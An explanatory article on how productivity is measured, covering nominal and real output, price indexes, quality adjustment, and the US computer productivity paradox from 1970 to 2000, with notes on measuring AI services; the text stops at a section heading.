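# Nominal and Real Productivity Gains from New Technology, and How Measured Output Can Rise While Value Falls

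## What productivity figures measure

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy, industry or firm produces to the labour, equipment and materials it uses. Differences in productivity explain about two-thirds of the gap in income per person between countries, according to *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organisation RAND.

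Whether new technology raises measured productivity depends partly on the technology and partly on how statisticians measure output. Cars, haircuts and legal opinions have no common unit except money, so statisticians add up what buyers paid and then try to remove any increase that comes from higher prices. Removing too little can make measured output rise while people get no more from what firms make, and removing too much can keep it flat while people get a good deal more. Economists argued for years over whether such errors helped explain the American "productivity paradox" of the 1970s and 1980s, when firms bought large numbers of computers and measured productivity barely responded.

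### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, with output adjusted for price changes. *Productivity Measures*, a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), counts all time at work as hours, including coffee breaks, paid travel between job sites and machine downtime, but excludes paid holidays. Overhead, meaning time staff spend managing, supporting, checking and coordinating instead of doing the work itself, therefore counts the same as any other time.

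Labour productivity goes up whenever each worker has more equipment, even if nobody has found a better way of using it. Total factor productivity (BLS also says "multifactor productivity") is the growth in output left over after an allowance for growth in both labour and capital. The calculation goes back to the economist Robert Solow in the 1950s:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour) − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital)

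Suppose output grows 4 percent in a year, hours 1 percent and the stock of equipment 4 percent, and labour makes up two-thirds of costs and capital one-third. Labour productivity grows about 3 percent. Extra labour accounts for two-thirds of a percentage point of the output growth and extra equipment for one and a third percentage points, so total factor productivity grows 2 percent. The remaining point of labour productivity growth comes from more equipment per worker, which economists call capital deepening.

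Total factor productivity is a remainder, so it includes everything the two allowances leave out, including better methods, better management, economies of scale and, as the OECD notes, measurement errors. It can also lag well behind labour productivity in an investment boom. Sytsma points out that building data centres raises output per hour almost mechanically, while total factor productivity usually takes longer to respond. A version adjusted for how intensively firms use staff and equipment grew only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

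### From nominal to real output

Nominal output is output valued at the prices of the time. To get real output, statisticians divide it by a price index, or deflator, set to 100 in a reference year. *Estimating Methods* (2023), part of the handbook of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, gives the example of a product with sales of $14 in a year when its index is 112. Real output is 14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 at reference-year prices. Nominal or real labour productivity is the corresponding output divided by hours worked.

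When there is more than one product, statisticians must also choose which year's prices to use. In another of BEA's examples, shoppers buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year, and 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in the second. Spending rises from $5 to $9, or 80 percent. The quantity of fruit grows 20 percent at first-year prices but 6 percent at second-year prices. Both figures are valid, because an apple cost twice as much as an orange in the first year and only 1.25 times as much in the second. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two, which gives 12.7 percent, and links such yearly changes into a chain.

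### A worked example

The effect of the price index is easier to follow in a firm with one product. Suppose a firm sells market reports and its staff work 1,000 hours every year. In the first year it sells 100 reports at $1,000 each, earning $100,000, or $100 per hour worked. It then buys new software.

Suppose the same staff now write 200 equally good reports instead of 100, and competition pushes the price down from $1,000 to $450. Sales fall from $100,000 to $90,000, so nominal output and nominal productivity both drop 10 percent. The price index falls from 100 to 45, so output at first-year prices is $90,000 ÷ 0.45, or $200,000. Real output has doubled, which is correct because customers get twice as many reports of the same quality and pay less in total.

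Now suppose that the 200 reports sell at $600 each and that each is half as useful as an old one. Sales rise 20 percent, to $120,000. The price per report falls to 60 percent of its old level, and a price index of 60 again gives real output of $200,000, double the old figure. But a customer needs two new reports, costing $1,200, to get the use of one old one. Measured by usefulness, the price has risen 20 percent, so the index should be 120 and real output is unchanged at $100,000. This is a quality adjustment. Statisticians treat a better product at the same price as a price cut, and a worse one as a price rise.

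| | Reports sold | Price | Nominal output | Price index | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | $1,000 | $100,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Equally good reports | 200 | $450 | $90,000 | 45 | $200,000 |
| Half as useful, no quality adjustment | 200 | $600 | $120,000 | 60 | $200,000 |
| Half as useful, with quality adjustment | 200 | $600 | $120,000 | 120 | $100,000 |

Finally, suppose that readers no longer trust the reports and spend $10,000 worth of their time (at first-year prices) checking them. Value, meaning what the output is worth to its users minus the costs it puts on them, falls from $100,000 to $90,000. Even a perfect price index for reports would leave out this loss, because the price does not include the readers' time. If the readers work for another firm, their hours lower that firm's measured productivity, but the statistics leave out the hours of members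 of the public entirely. SERVSIG, a group of researchers on services, makes the same complaint about digital services in general, where customers fill in forms, upload documents and work out the rules for themselves.

It is fair to object that a report must be worth at least $600 to someone who pays $600 for it, and that calling it "half as useful" replaces the buyer's opinion with an economist's. National accounts use prices for roughly this reason. But the price shows only the minimum the report is worth to the buyer, who might have been willing to pay $1,500 for last year's report. The buyer also may not know how good a report is until they have read it.

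### How statisticians adjust for quality

The simplest method is the matched model. Price collectors follow the same variety of a product over time, so any change in its price is a true price change. According to BEA, this works well for fairly standardised goods and less well when products change fast. For those, statisticians can use the hedonic method, a regression that estimates how much each characteristic of a product, such as a computer's memory, adds to its price, and then hold the characteristics constant. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), the consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, which means that a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 computer had become that much cheaper, though few shoppers in 2018 wanted such a machine.

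The faulty calculation for the half-useful reports uses what BEA calls a unit value index, which tracks average value per item without holding quality or the mix of items constant. Statisticians know this weakness, but a better method is hard to apply to a product like a report because nobody records how useful each one is. A price collector who finds a forty-page market report on sale in both years could easily mistake the two for the same product.

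AI services show how much measures of real output can depend on the price index. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated that American spending on AI computing grew from about $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. To deflate the part spent on running models for users, they tracked the lowest price at which a buyer could get a given level of performance on standard tests. That price fell about 97 percent a year per token (roughly a word fragment). Because models' answers were also getting about 2.2 times longer each year, the effective price decline was 94 percent. With this adjustment, nominal spending that grew about 2.4-fold a year became real output that grew about 39-fold.

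Other indexes show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an OECD price index covering several types of AI model, which fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, an average of about 58 percent a year. At that rate, the same growth in spending would mean roughly a sixfold rise in real output each year. The choice between 39-fold and sixfold depends on how much buyers gain from a model that matches last year's test scores for less money. Korinek and McKelvey themselves call the link between test performance and economic value uncertain.

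### Money, counts and value

People use "output" to mean the money that work brings in, the number of things made, or the good that those things do. Counted output is the number of items, such as lines of code, reports, or doctor visits, regardless of what each is worth. In the example, counted output doubles whether the new reports are as useful as the old ones or only half as useful.

National accounts estimate real output by adjusting money values with price indexes. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, notes that output per hour rests on three separate series (nominal spending and incomes, prices, and hours), all subject to error and revision. Company dashboards mostly use counts, which are easy to collect and need no prices, but counts can overstate gains in value. MIT Sloan describes research in which AI coding tools led developers to release more apps without a matching rise in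 downloads or user reviews. Downloads and reviews measure value only roughly, but unlike a count of releases, they depend on people wanting the app.

Surveys come closer to measuring value, but they record people's impressions of their own time. The newsletter Platformer reported a survey in which the AI consulting firm Section asked 5,000 white-collar workers how much time AI saved them. Two-thirds of rank-and-file employees said zero to two hours a week, while more than 40 percent of executives said more than eight. Even accurate answers would not show how valuable the saved hours were. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore separates uplift in speed, the factor by which AI speeds up particular tasks, from uplift in value, the factor by which it raises the value of a person's work.

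Research papers differ in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), which studies more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms, measures labour productivity as revenue per employee. Because this is a money measure, the firm with 200 equally good reports would appear to have become 10 percent less productive. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which uses Canadian firm data, subtracts purchased inputs from revenue, then divides the result by an industry price index and by the number of workers. That is closer to real productivity, but all firms in an industry share one index. If the report firm cut its price to $450 while its competitors still charged $1,000, the index would hardly move and the firm would still look less productive.

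Economists use "nominal productivity" to mean only output per hour or per worker at current prices. The European statistical office publishes it that way, and DBnomics' *Labour productivity and unit labour costs* lists separate series for nominal and real labour productivity per hour worked. Popular writers often use "nominal" more loosely, for gains that exist in name only, such as a longer list of finished documents. Such gains are increases in counted output, and nominal productivity in the economists' sense may be falling at the same time.

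Confusing nominal and real output can also lead to wrong conclusions about where gains go. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, a Fortune article about AI, wrote that "gains in one column get erased by falling prices in another". This is true of nominal output but not of real output with a sound price index, which removes the effect of the price fall, as the case of the $450 reports shows. Falling prices can still affect real output, however. If a product becomes so cheap that people spend less on it in total, it gets a smaller weight in the national figure, and later increases in its quantity count for less. If the index does not capture the price fall at all, the gain disappears from measured real output too.

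### Final and intermediate output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of final output, meaning the goods and services that people, governments and foreigners buy for use, plus what businesses add to their buildings, equipment, software and inventories. An intermediate input is anything one firm buys from another and uses up in production. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) uses tyres as an example. A tyre plant's sales include the tyres, and so do the sales of the car maker that fits them, so adding up all sales would count the tyres twice. BEA instead adds up value added, which is each firm's output less its intermediate inputs, and the total equals GDP. In 2012 the gross output of all American industries was $29.2 trillion and GDP was $16.3 trillion.

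A market report sold to a car maker is counted in the same way as a tyre. If it costs $600, it raises the report firm's value added by $600 and lowers the car maker's by $600. GDP grows only if the report helps the car maker to sell more or better cars, or to make them with fewer resources. When the car maker's own staff write a report for their managers, nothing is sold. Their hours count towards the hours worked in the car industry, but the report is not counted as output. If software lets them write twice as many reports, labour productivity changes only if the number of cars, their quality or the hours needed to build them changes.

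Software that a firm writes for its own use is an important exception, because BEA treats it as investment, and so as final output. BEA values it at the market price of similar products or at what it cost to make. Under the cost method, a team that writes the same program in half the hours appears to have produced about half as much in nominal terms. Real output stays the same only if the price index for software falls in proportion.

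Most uses of AI at work are intermediate inputs. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that firms buy AI services as inputs, often bundled into office software, and that official classifications are too coarse to identify them. They compare this with steam engines. Input-output tables from the time, had they existed, would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system that connected the two. Household purchases are smaller than the number of users suggests, since Coyle and Poquiz estimate that only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in May 2025 paid for it.

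### Why services are hard to measure

Dividing by a price index requires a clearly defined unit of output to price. Sytsma observes that a car factory's output is easy to count, while that of a hospital, a law firm or a university is much harder to define. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same problem with songs, asking whether the unit should be length or complexity, and whether a machine-made song should count as much as one by Taylor Swift.

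*AI Dark Output*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, points out that there is no unit of legal services, only lawyers' receipts and surveys of what firms charge. This can distort the figures for legal work. Suppose a law firm drafts ten simple documents a month at $200 each and ten difficult ones at $1,000 each, for a total of $12,000 and an average of $600. Clients then begin to draft the simple ones with AI. The firm's receipts fall to $10,000 and its average price rises to $1,000, although it has not raised any prices. A statistician who used the average would conclude that prices had risen by two-thirds and real output had halved. At constant prices, the firm's output has fallen by only a sixth, and the clients still have all twenty documents. Tracking the price of each type of document would avoid the mistake about prices, but the output figures would still leave out the ten documents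 that clients draft themselves.

Government and nonprofit services often have no price. BEA values those provided free, or nearly free, by what they cost to produce, which is largely pay. Output measured this way moves with the number of staff, so it implies little or no productivity growth whatever the staff achieve. BLS leaves these activities out of its business-sector figures for that reason. If a public school teaches better with the same teachers, measured American business productivity does not change, and a broader measure that set the school's output equal to its costs would barely change either.

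## Computers in the United States, 1970 to 2000

American firms bought their first large numbers of computers during the slowest stretch of productivity growth since the Second World War. *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (BLS, 2009) dates the slowdown from the early 1970s to 1995. The BLS index of total factor productivity, listed in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database as *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), rose about 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 0.3 percent from 1973 to 1995, 1.5 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 0.6 percent from 2004 to 2019.

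Labour productivity followed the same pattern. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) puts its growth at 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 percent after that. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the earlier rate and about 63 years at the later one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) gives growth of 2.8 percent a year for 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent for 2005 to 2016.

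### Computer spending and Solow's remark

Business investment in computers grew by more than 30 percent a year from the early 1970s, according to a 1998 essay in The New York Review of Books. Attewell's *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* puts business spending in 1990 at $61 billion on hardware, $18 billion on purchased software and $75 billion on data processing and computer services.

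Computers' share of equipment investment depends on the price index used. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, computers rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 percent of real equipment investment in 1996. Triplett puts the share at about 14 percent for 1997. The difference probably comes from the price index, because a real figure values 1996 computers at the much higher prices of an earlier reference year.

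In July 1987 Robert Solow reviewed a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman on the decline of American manufacturing. In the review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, he remarked in passing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists spent the next decade trying to explain this observation, which became known as the productivity paradox. Triplett thinks Solow must have meant total factor productivity, which capital deepening leaves unchanged. But labour productivity had slowed too, so the distinction does not remove the puzzle.

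Part of the puzzle came from figures that BLS later revised. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, quoted the official estimates of the time for 1988 to 1996, which were 0.83 percent a year for labour productivity and 0.11 percent for total factor productivity. The current series give about 1.6 percent for labour productivity (FRED, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2025) and about 0.5 percent for total factor productivity. One reason is that BEA began to count software as investment only in 1999. Total factor productivity still grew at only a quarter of its pre-1973 pace, so the revisions reduced the slowdown but did not remove it.

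### The small share of computers in the economy

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve, doubted that there was much to explain. In Oliner and Sichel (1994), *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, they asked how much growth anyone should have expected from computers. Their method rearranges the formula for total factor productivity and treats computers as a separate kind of capital:

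growth in output = (computers' income share × growth in computer capital) + (other capital's income share × growth in other capital) + (labour's income share × growth in labour) + growth in total factor productivity

The income share of computers is the part of all income that they earn for their owners. If that share is 1 percent and the stock of computers grows 20 percent a year, computers add 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 percentage points, to annual growth, even though the stock doubles in four years. To offset the 1.8-point fall in labour productivity growth after 1973, a stock with the same income share would have had to grow 180 percent a year.

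Nobody observes the income share directly, because firms mostly own their computers and do not rent them. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate it like this:

income share = (net return + depreciation rate + rate at which prices fall) × value of the stock ÷ total output

For personal computers in 1997, one study used a net return of 4 percent, depreciation of 30 percent and a price fall of 34 percent. A computer therefore had to earn 68 percent of its value in a year to be worth buying. At that rate, a stock of computers worth 2 percent of annual output would earn about 1.4 percent of total income, which was the study's average share for all computer hardware from 1991 to 1995. The hardware stock grew about 17 percent a year in that period, so it added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth.

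Of every 68 cents a personal computer earned, 64 cents only offset its loss of value. Gross domestic product does not subtract depreciation, so all 68 cents count as output. Stephen Roach, then chief economist at Morgan Stanley, estimated in *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that about 60 percent of corporate spending on information technology in the 1990s replaced outdated equipment. The quarter-point gain was small, and much of it only made up for depreciation.

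The calculation assumes that computers earned the same net return as any other capital. Some economists thought they earned far more, but when Oliner and Sichel allowed for a higher return, the contribution of computers rose only modestly, from about 0.2 to between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points a year.

A more serious objection is that they answer a different question from Solow's. They explain why a boom in computer buying added little to growth, but not why total factor productivity, a separate term in the formula, almost stopped growing. Triplett and David both make this point, and Oliner and Sichel accept it, saying their framework attributes the 1970s slowdown to a mysterious fall in total factor productivity growth. Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist who had studied productivity for decades, concluded that the slowdown was "a problem, but not a computer problem".

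### Badly measured services

Griliches had pointed out in 1994 that more than 70 percent of private computer investment had gone to trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, which he called the "unmeasurable sectors". He suggested that computers could have produced large gains there that the data missed.

A withdrawal from a cash machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but customers made smaller withdrawals and about twice as many of them, so the bank saved almost nothing. Customers gained by getting cash at any hour, but banks usually did not charge for that, so it added nothing to measured output. The gain to customers also had limits. Triplett describes a large bank that quickly lost many customers when it tried to steer them away from its tellers.

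He also describes a toy company that uses computers and cheap telecommunications to move manufacturing to Asia and billing to an offshore financial centre. Its profits rise. Only the head office, which chooses, designs and markets the toys, stays in the United States, and statisticians have no agreed way to measure what a head office produces.

It is hard to show that errors in measuring services were large enough to explain the slowdown in labour productivity growth after 1973. Such errors may also overstate productivity growth. Using a better measure of bank output, Allen Berger and Loretta Mester found that total factor productivity in banking fell during years when the BLS figure for labour productivity in banks rose sharply. Services that count as final output were about 43 percent of private demand outside housing. For errors in services to explain the whole 1.8-point slowdown, statisticians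 would have had to understate growth in services by an additional 4.2 points a year after 1973. The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that reviewed the consumer price index in the 1990s, estimated that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year, of which consumer services accounted for about 0.4.

Even that 0.4 explains a slowdown only if the measurement error was smaller before 1973, and Triplett found little evidence that it was. Services did become a larger part of the economy, but gradually, while productivity growth dropped abruptly. He guessed that mismeasurement hid some of what computers contributed but could not resolve the paradox.

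The economist Kevin Stiroh looked for signs of uncounted output in data on 35 industries. He found that in services that invested heavily in computers, total factor productivity growth fell as the stock of computers rose, as one would expect if their output were going uncounted. But he found the same pattern in the stone, clay and glass industry, where there have been few complaints about measurement.

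Roach thought the larger error was in hours worked. Laptops, mobile phones and pagers let white-collar staff work outside the office, and official surveys of employers tended to miss those hours. Using hours from the government's survey of households, he found that productivity in services had grown 0.1 percent a year from 1964 to 1996, not 0.3 percent. In a Harris poll the median working week rose from 40.6 hours in 1973 to 50.8 in 1997, and if those answers were right, true productivity growth would be lower still. People's estimates of their own hours are not very reliable, but any undercount of hours makes measured productivity too high.

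### Wasted spending and profits moved between firms

Roach's own explanation was that much of the money had been wasted. As Attewell recounts, he had expected productivity in services to surge in the mid-1980s, once office workers had as much equipment to work with as factory workers did. By 1987 service firms held 84 percent of the country's information technology, but by his estimate white-collar productivity was no higher than in the mid-1960s. Roach blamed executives who spent large sums with no way to find out whether the systems were worth the money.

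Businesses could waste computers in several ways. Legal briefs became much thicker after lawyers got word processors, without any sign that law firms had become more efficient, according to the 1998 essay in The New York Review of Books. Triplett observes that a faster computer does not help much with typing a letter, because the typist is the bottleneck. Some offices also cut support staff to pay for the equipment, and Peter Sassone's office studies measured how this affected the work of the remaining managers and professionals.

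In a 1993 review of the evidence, Erik Brynjolfsson also suggested that computers might benefit the firms that bought them without benefiting the economy as a whole. For example, two insurers might each spend $10 million on a system for finding the other's most profitable customers. If each wins as many customers as it loses, together they sell the same amount of insurance as before but have spent $20 million, so the industry's total factor productivity falls. Buying the system still makes sense for each insurer, because an insurer without it would lose its best customers.

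Attewell sorted the early tests by what they compared. Ernst Berndt and Catherine Morrison studied 20 manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1986 and found no significant link between information technology and profitability. Industries that had more of the technology tended to have lower labour productivity. Paul Strassmann compared 292 businesses, most of them manufacturers, and found that the top performers spent about as much on information technology as firms with below-average results. His finding also counts against Brynjolfsson's suggestion that computers moved profits between firms, because the heavy spenders should then have earned more.

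Other researchers found benefits. Paul Osterman estimated that a 10 percent larger stock of computers was associated with a 1.8 percent fall in clerical employment between 1972 and 1978, after allowing for changes in output. Timothy Bresnahan concluded that mainframes were worth at least one and a half to two times their cost to financial firms and their customers between 1958 and 1982. He inferred this from how much more computing the firms bought as it became cheaper, so his result assumes that buyers knew what the machines were worth to them. Attewell objects that many buyers had little idea.

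Better data gave more favorable results. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Growth in a firm's computer capital was associated with significant growth in its output within a year, and the estimated effect was several times larger over five to seven years. Computers were therefore probably not generally useless to the firms that owned them. The gains could still have been transfers between firms, since one company's extra sales may be another's lost sales. Only data for whole industries could settle that.

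### The dynamo

In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric dynamo and suggested that their effects might also grow with time. The first American central power station opened in the early 1880s, but electricity had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when electric motors supplied slightly more than half of factories' mechanical power.

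The gains from electric power were delayed mostly by the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other gains. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This layout required new buildings, and owners were slow to abandon old factories that still ran.

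David argued that computers needed the same kinds of changes in skills, organisation, law and habits, and that these typically take decades. In the meantime, firms spend money on experiments that fail. He did not think a recovery was guaranteed.

The New York Review of Books essay objected to the comparison between computers and electricity on the grounds that electricity owed much of its value to other inventions, such as the assembly line and household appliances, and that productivity grew faster during electrification than in the 25 years after 1973. David's own figures partly support this objection. He estimates that total factor productivity, adjusted for the quality of labour and capital, grew at close to 1.4 percent a year throughout the period from 1890 to 1966, and at 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Growth did not collapse like that while American industry converted to electric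 motors. The history of the dynamo is a good explanation for the delay in the benefits of computers, but it does not explain the fall in productivity growth well.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson built on the idea of slow reorganisation to explain how productivity figures go wrong. A firm that buys new technology also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and learn to manage the new arrangement. This work creates lasting value, much as building a warehouse does, but the national accounts mostly do not record it as investment.

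If the staff of the market-report firm spend 100 of their 1,000 hours learning the new software and rewriting their procedures, they finish 90 reports in the year instead of 100. At $1,000 a report, measured output falls from $100,000 to $90,000. But the staff have also produced know-how that cost $10,000 to create, and counting it as output would bring the total back to $100,000.

Two years later the same staff, working the same hours, write 110 reports of the same quality. Measured labour productivity is 22 percent above its low point but only 10 percent above where it started. The new level of $110 an hour is correct. Measured total factor productivity is now too high, because the statistician never recorded the know-how as capital and so attributes the whole gain to better methods, when some of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs,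 roughly in the shape of a J.

According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, measured productivity across a whole economy is too low while firms invest in unrecorded assets at a higher rate than in other capital, and too high later, when those assets begin to raise measured output. If firms reorganised at a steady pace for ever, the two errors would roughly cancel. The three economists see this pattern in steam, electricity and perhaps computers, where about 25 years of slow growth preceded the surge that began in 1995. They estimate the hidden investment from stock-market values, reasoning that investors pay more for a firm that has built up know-how. But share prices also reflect optimism, which was high in the late 1990s.

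In 1999 Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve added the disruption caused by new equipment to the growth-accounting formula. He estimated that computers reduced growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year from the mid-1970s to 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought this estimate was too large, because Kiley's model implies that the cost of support and upkeep drops sharply once the buying boom ends, and mature computer systems still need a great deal of both.

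The J-curve cannot explain the entire slowdown. If true total factor productivity had kept growing at 1.9 percent a year after 1973 while the measured rate was 0.3 percent, unrecorded investment would have had to reach about 40 percent of recorded output by 1995. American firms were spending a few percent of output on computing at the time. Their unrecorded investment could plausibly have been several times their computer spending, but not 40 percent of output.

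### Where the late-1990s gains arose

From 1996 to 1999, labour productivity grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than in the first half of the decade. Oliner and Sichel applied their 1994 method to the new figures and this time attributed most of the speedup to information technology.

| Contribution to labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
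|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital per hour | 0.48 | 0.94 | +0.46 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.04 |
| Skills and experience of workers | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Total factor productivity in making computers and their chips | 0.21 | 0.47 | +0.26 |
| Total factor productivity elsewhere | 0.36 | 0.78 | +0.43 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.61 | 2.66 | +1.05 |

Firms' use of information technology and the growing efficiency of computer makers together account for 0.72 of the 1.05 points, or about two-thirds. Hardware now had an income share of 1.8 percent and its stock was growing 36 percent a year, so it added 0.62 points to annual output growth, up from 0.24. (Small discrepancies are due to rounding.)

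Robert Gordon of Northwestern University at first drew a much narrower conclusion, that productivity growth had accelerated lastingly only among computer makers and not among the millions of firms that used computers. Computer makers' labour productivity growth rose from 25.1 to 35.1 percent a year and their share of output from 0.9 to 1.5 percent, so their contribution increased by 0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1, or 0.3 percentage points. Gordon thought the rest of the acceleration was a temporary effect of the boom. After BEA revised the accounts, he put the lasting acceleration at 0.5 points, so computer makers no longer explained all of it. His calculation and the efficiency row in the table both depend on the price index for computers, which determines how fast the industry's real output grew.

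Estimates of how much the use of computers added to annual output growth in 1996 to 1998 ranged widely. Dale Jorgenson and Stiroh found 0.36 percentage points and Karl Whelan found 0.82, while Kiley's figure was still negative. The positive estimates differ mainly because they use different rates for how quickly old machines lose their usefulness and include different amounts of the economy. E-commerce contributed very little. Oliner and Sichel assumed that online sales of $135 billion in 1999 saved a tenth of the cost of selling the same goods offline. That comes to about $15 billion in an economy producing $7 trillion, or less than 0.1 points a year.

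All the positive estimates share a weakness, which is that growth accounting assumes each computer earned a normal return and calculates its contribution from that, without testing whether it was useful. Roach estimated that firms spent perhaps $600 billion fixing computers that could not handle dates after 1999, so that their systems would go on doing what they already did. If the accounts recorded any of this spending as investment, growth accounting would have assumed that it earned a normal return too.

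In a 2002 study in the *American Economic Review*, Stiroh tested the link between computers and productivity growth by comparing industries. Those that had invested most heavily in information technology by the mid-1990s had larger increases in productivity growth afterwards than the others did. Industries that made information technology or used it intensively accounted for practically all of the national acceleration, and the remaining industries contributed nothing on balance. This is evidence against the view that computers only moved profits between competitors, because such transfers cancel out within an industry. It is weaker evidence that computers caused the acceleration, because well-run, growing industries may buy more computers and also improve for other reasons.

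In a 2001 report on American productivity growth, the consulting firm McKinsey divided the economy into 59 sectors and found that six accounted for almost the whole net acceleration after 1995: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In the other 53, which had also bought a great deal of information technology, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. McKinsey credited competition and better management along with computers. In general merchandise retailing the main cause was Walmart, whose large stores, efficient logistics and early use of electronic data exchange forced its rivals to copy it. Computers were essential to much of this, but a rival that bought the same computers without the rest would have gained little, which is close to what David had argued about electric motors.

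Roach predicted in 1998 that the next recession would test whether the gains were real. It came in 2001, and total factor productivity grew about 2.2 percent a year over the following three years, faster than during the boom, even though computer buying had slowed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows growth in computer capital halving from 28.6 percent a year in 1990 to 2000 to 14.4 percent in 2000 to 2007, while labour productivity growth rose from 2.2 to 2.7 percent. The small-share formula cannot explain why the acceleration continued as investment fell off. The J-curve can, since firms would by then have been benefiting from their earlier spending on reorganisation. Harsh cost-cutting after the stock-market crash could also explain it, and the two effects cannot be separated in the national figures.

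### The slowdown after 2004

The productivity surge ended in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis of 2008. Murray's *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) reports that labour productivity in the business sector grew 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent a year from 2004 to 2015, a slowdown as large as the one after 1973. Some economists think growth simply returned to its normal pace of 1974 to 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2021), and Gordon has called the surge a one-off.

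Others revived Griliches's explanation. People were now spending hours a day on smartphones, search engines and social networks, most of which cost nothing to use, so measured output could be missing gains in value. Two groups of economists tested whether these missing gains could explain the slowdown.

In 2017 Chad Syverson published four checks on whether the productivity slowdown was a measurement error. First, productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country produced or used. Second, he calculated that the slowdown had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output, while the largest available estimate of what consumers gained from the internet was less than a third of that. Third, if the missing output came from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true growth would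 have to have been several times the measured rate. Fourth, the official measure of total income had exceeded the official measure of total spending on output, as it would if firms were paying people to make things that they then gave away. But this gap had opened before the slowdown, as Oliner and Sichel had noticed in 2000, and the extra income was profits, not wages.

David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf re-estimated the price indexes in a 2016 study for the Brookings Institution. They found that official indexes understated how fast computers and communications equipment were improving, and that for some products the error had grown. But by then the United States made much less of this equipment at home. An error in the price of an imported computer has little effect on GDP, because the computer is counted as investment and subtracted as an import. Correcting the indexes therefore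 added more to growth in 1995 to 2004 than in the years after, which made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse.

People who use free digital services on a phone to find a restaurant or send photographs to relatives do gain, and the gain may be large. But it comes from making better use of leisure, as a good television programme does, and it does not mean that firms produce more per hour of work. Statisticians had always left out such benefits, including those of television, so their absence from the figures after 2004 could explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if they had suddenly become much larger.

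## Computer prices and the output of American factories

Computers make up a small part of American GDP, so their price index has had only a modest effect on growth figures for the whole economy, but it has had a much larger effect on those for manufacturing. *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman, 2018) reports that factory output, adjusted for prices, grew 97 percent as fast as private-sector output from 1979 to 2000. Yet manufacturing's share of private-sector jobs fell from 35 percent in 1953 to just under 10 percent in 2016, and its share of private-sector output at current prices fell from 33 to 13 percent.

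Many economists and journalists concluded that factories were producing as much as ever and had automated the jobs away, as farms had earlier. A New York Times reporter wrote in 2016 that manufacturing could not revive because it had never collapsed. Susan Houseman, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, replied that this account depended on one industry and on how statisticians priced its products.

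The automation story relies on a piece of arithmetic:

growth in employment = growth in real output − growth in real output per worker

If real output grows as fast in factories as elsewhere while employment grows more slowly, faster productivity growth must account for the whole difference. An error in the price index changes measured output growth and measured productivity growth by the same amount, so it can't be detected from the employment figures.

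### Pricing a computer by its features

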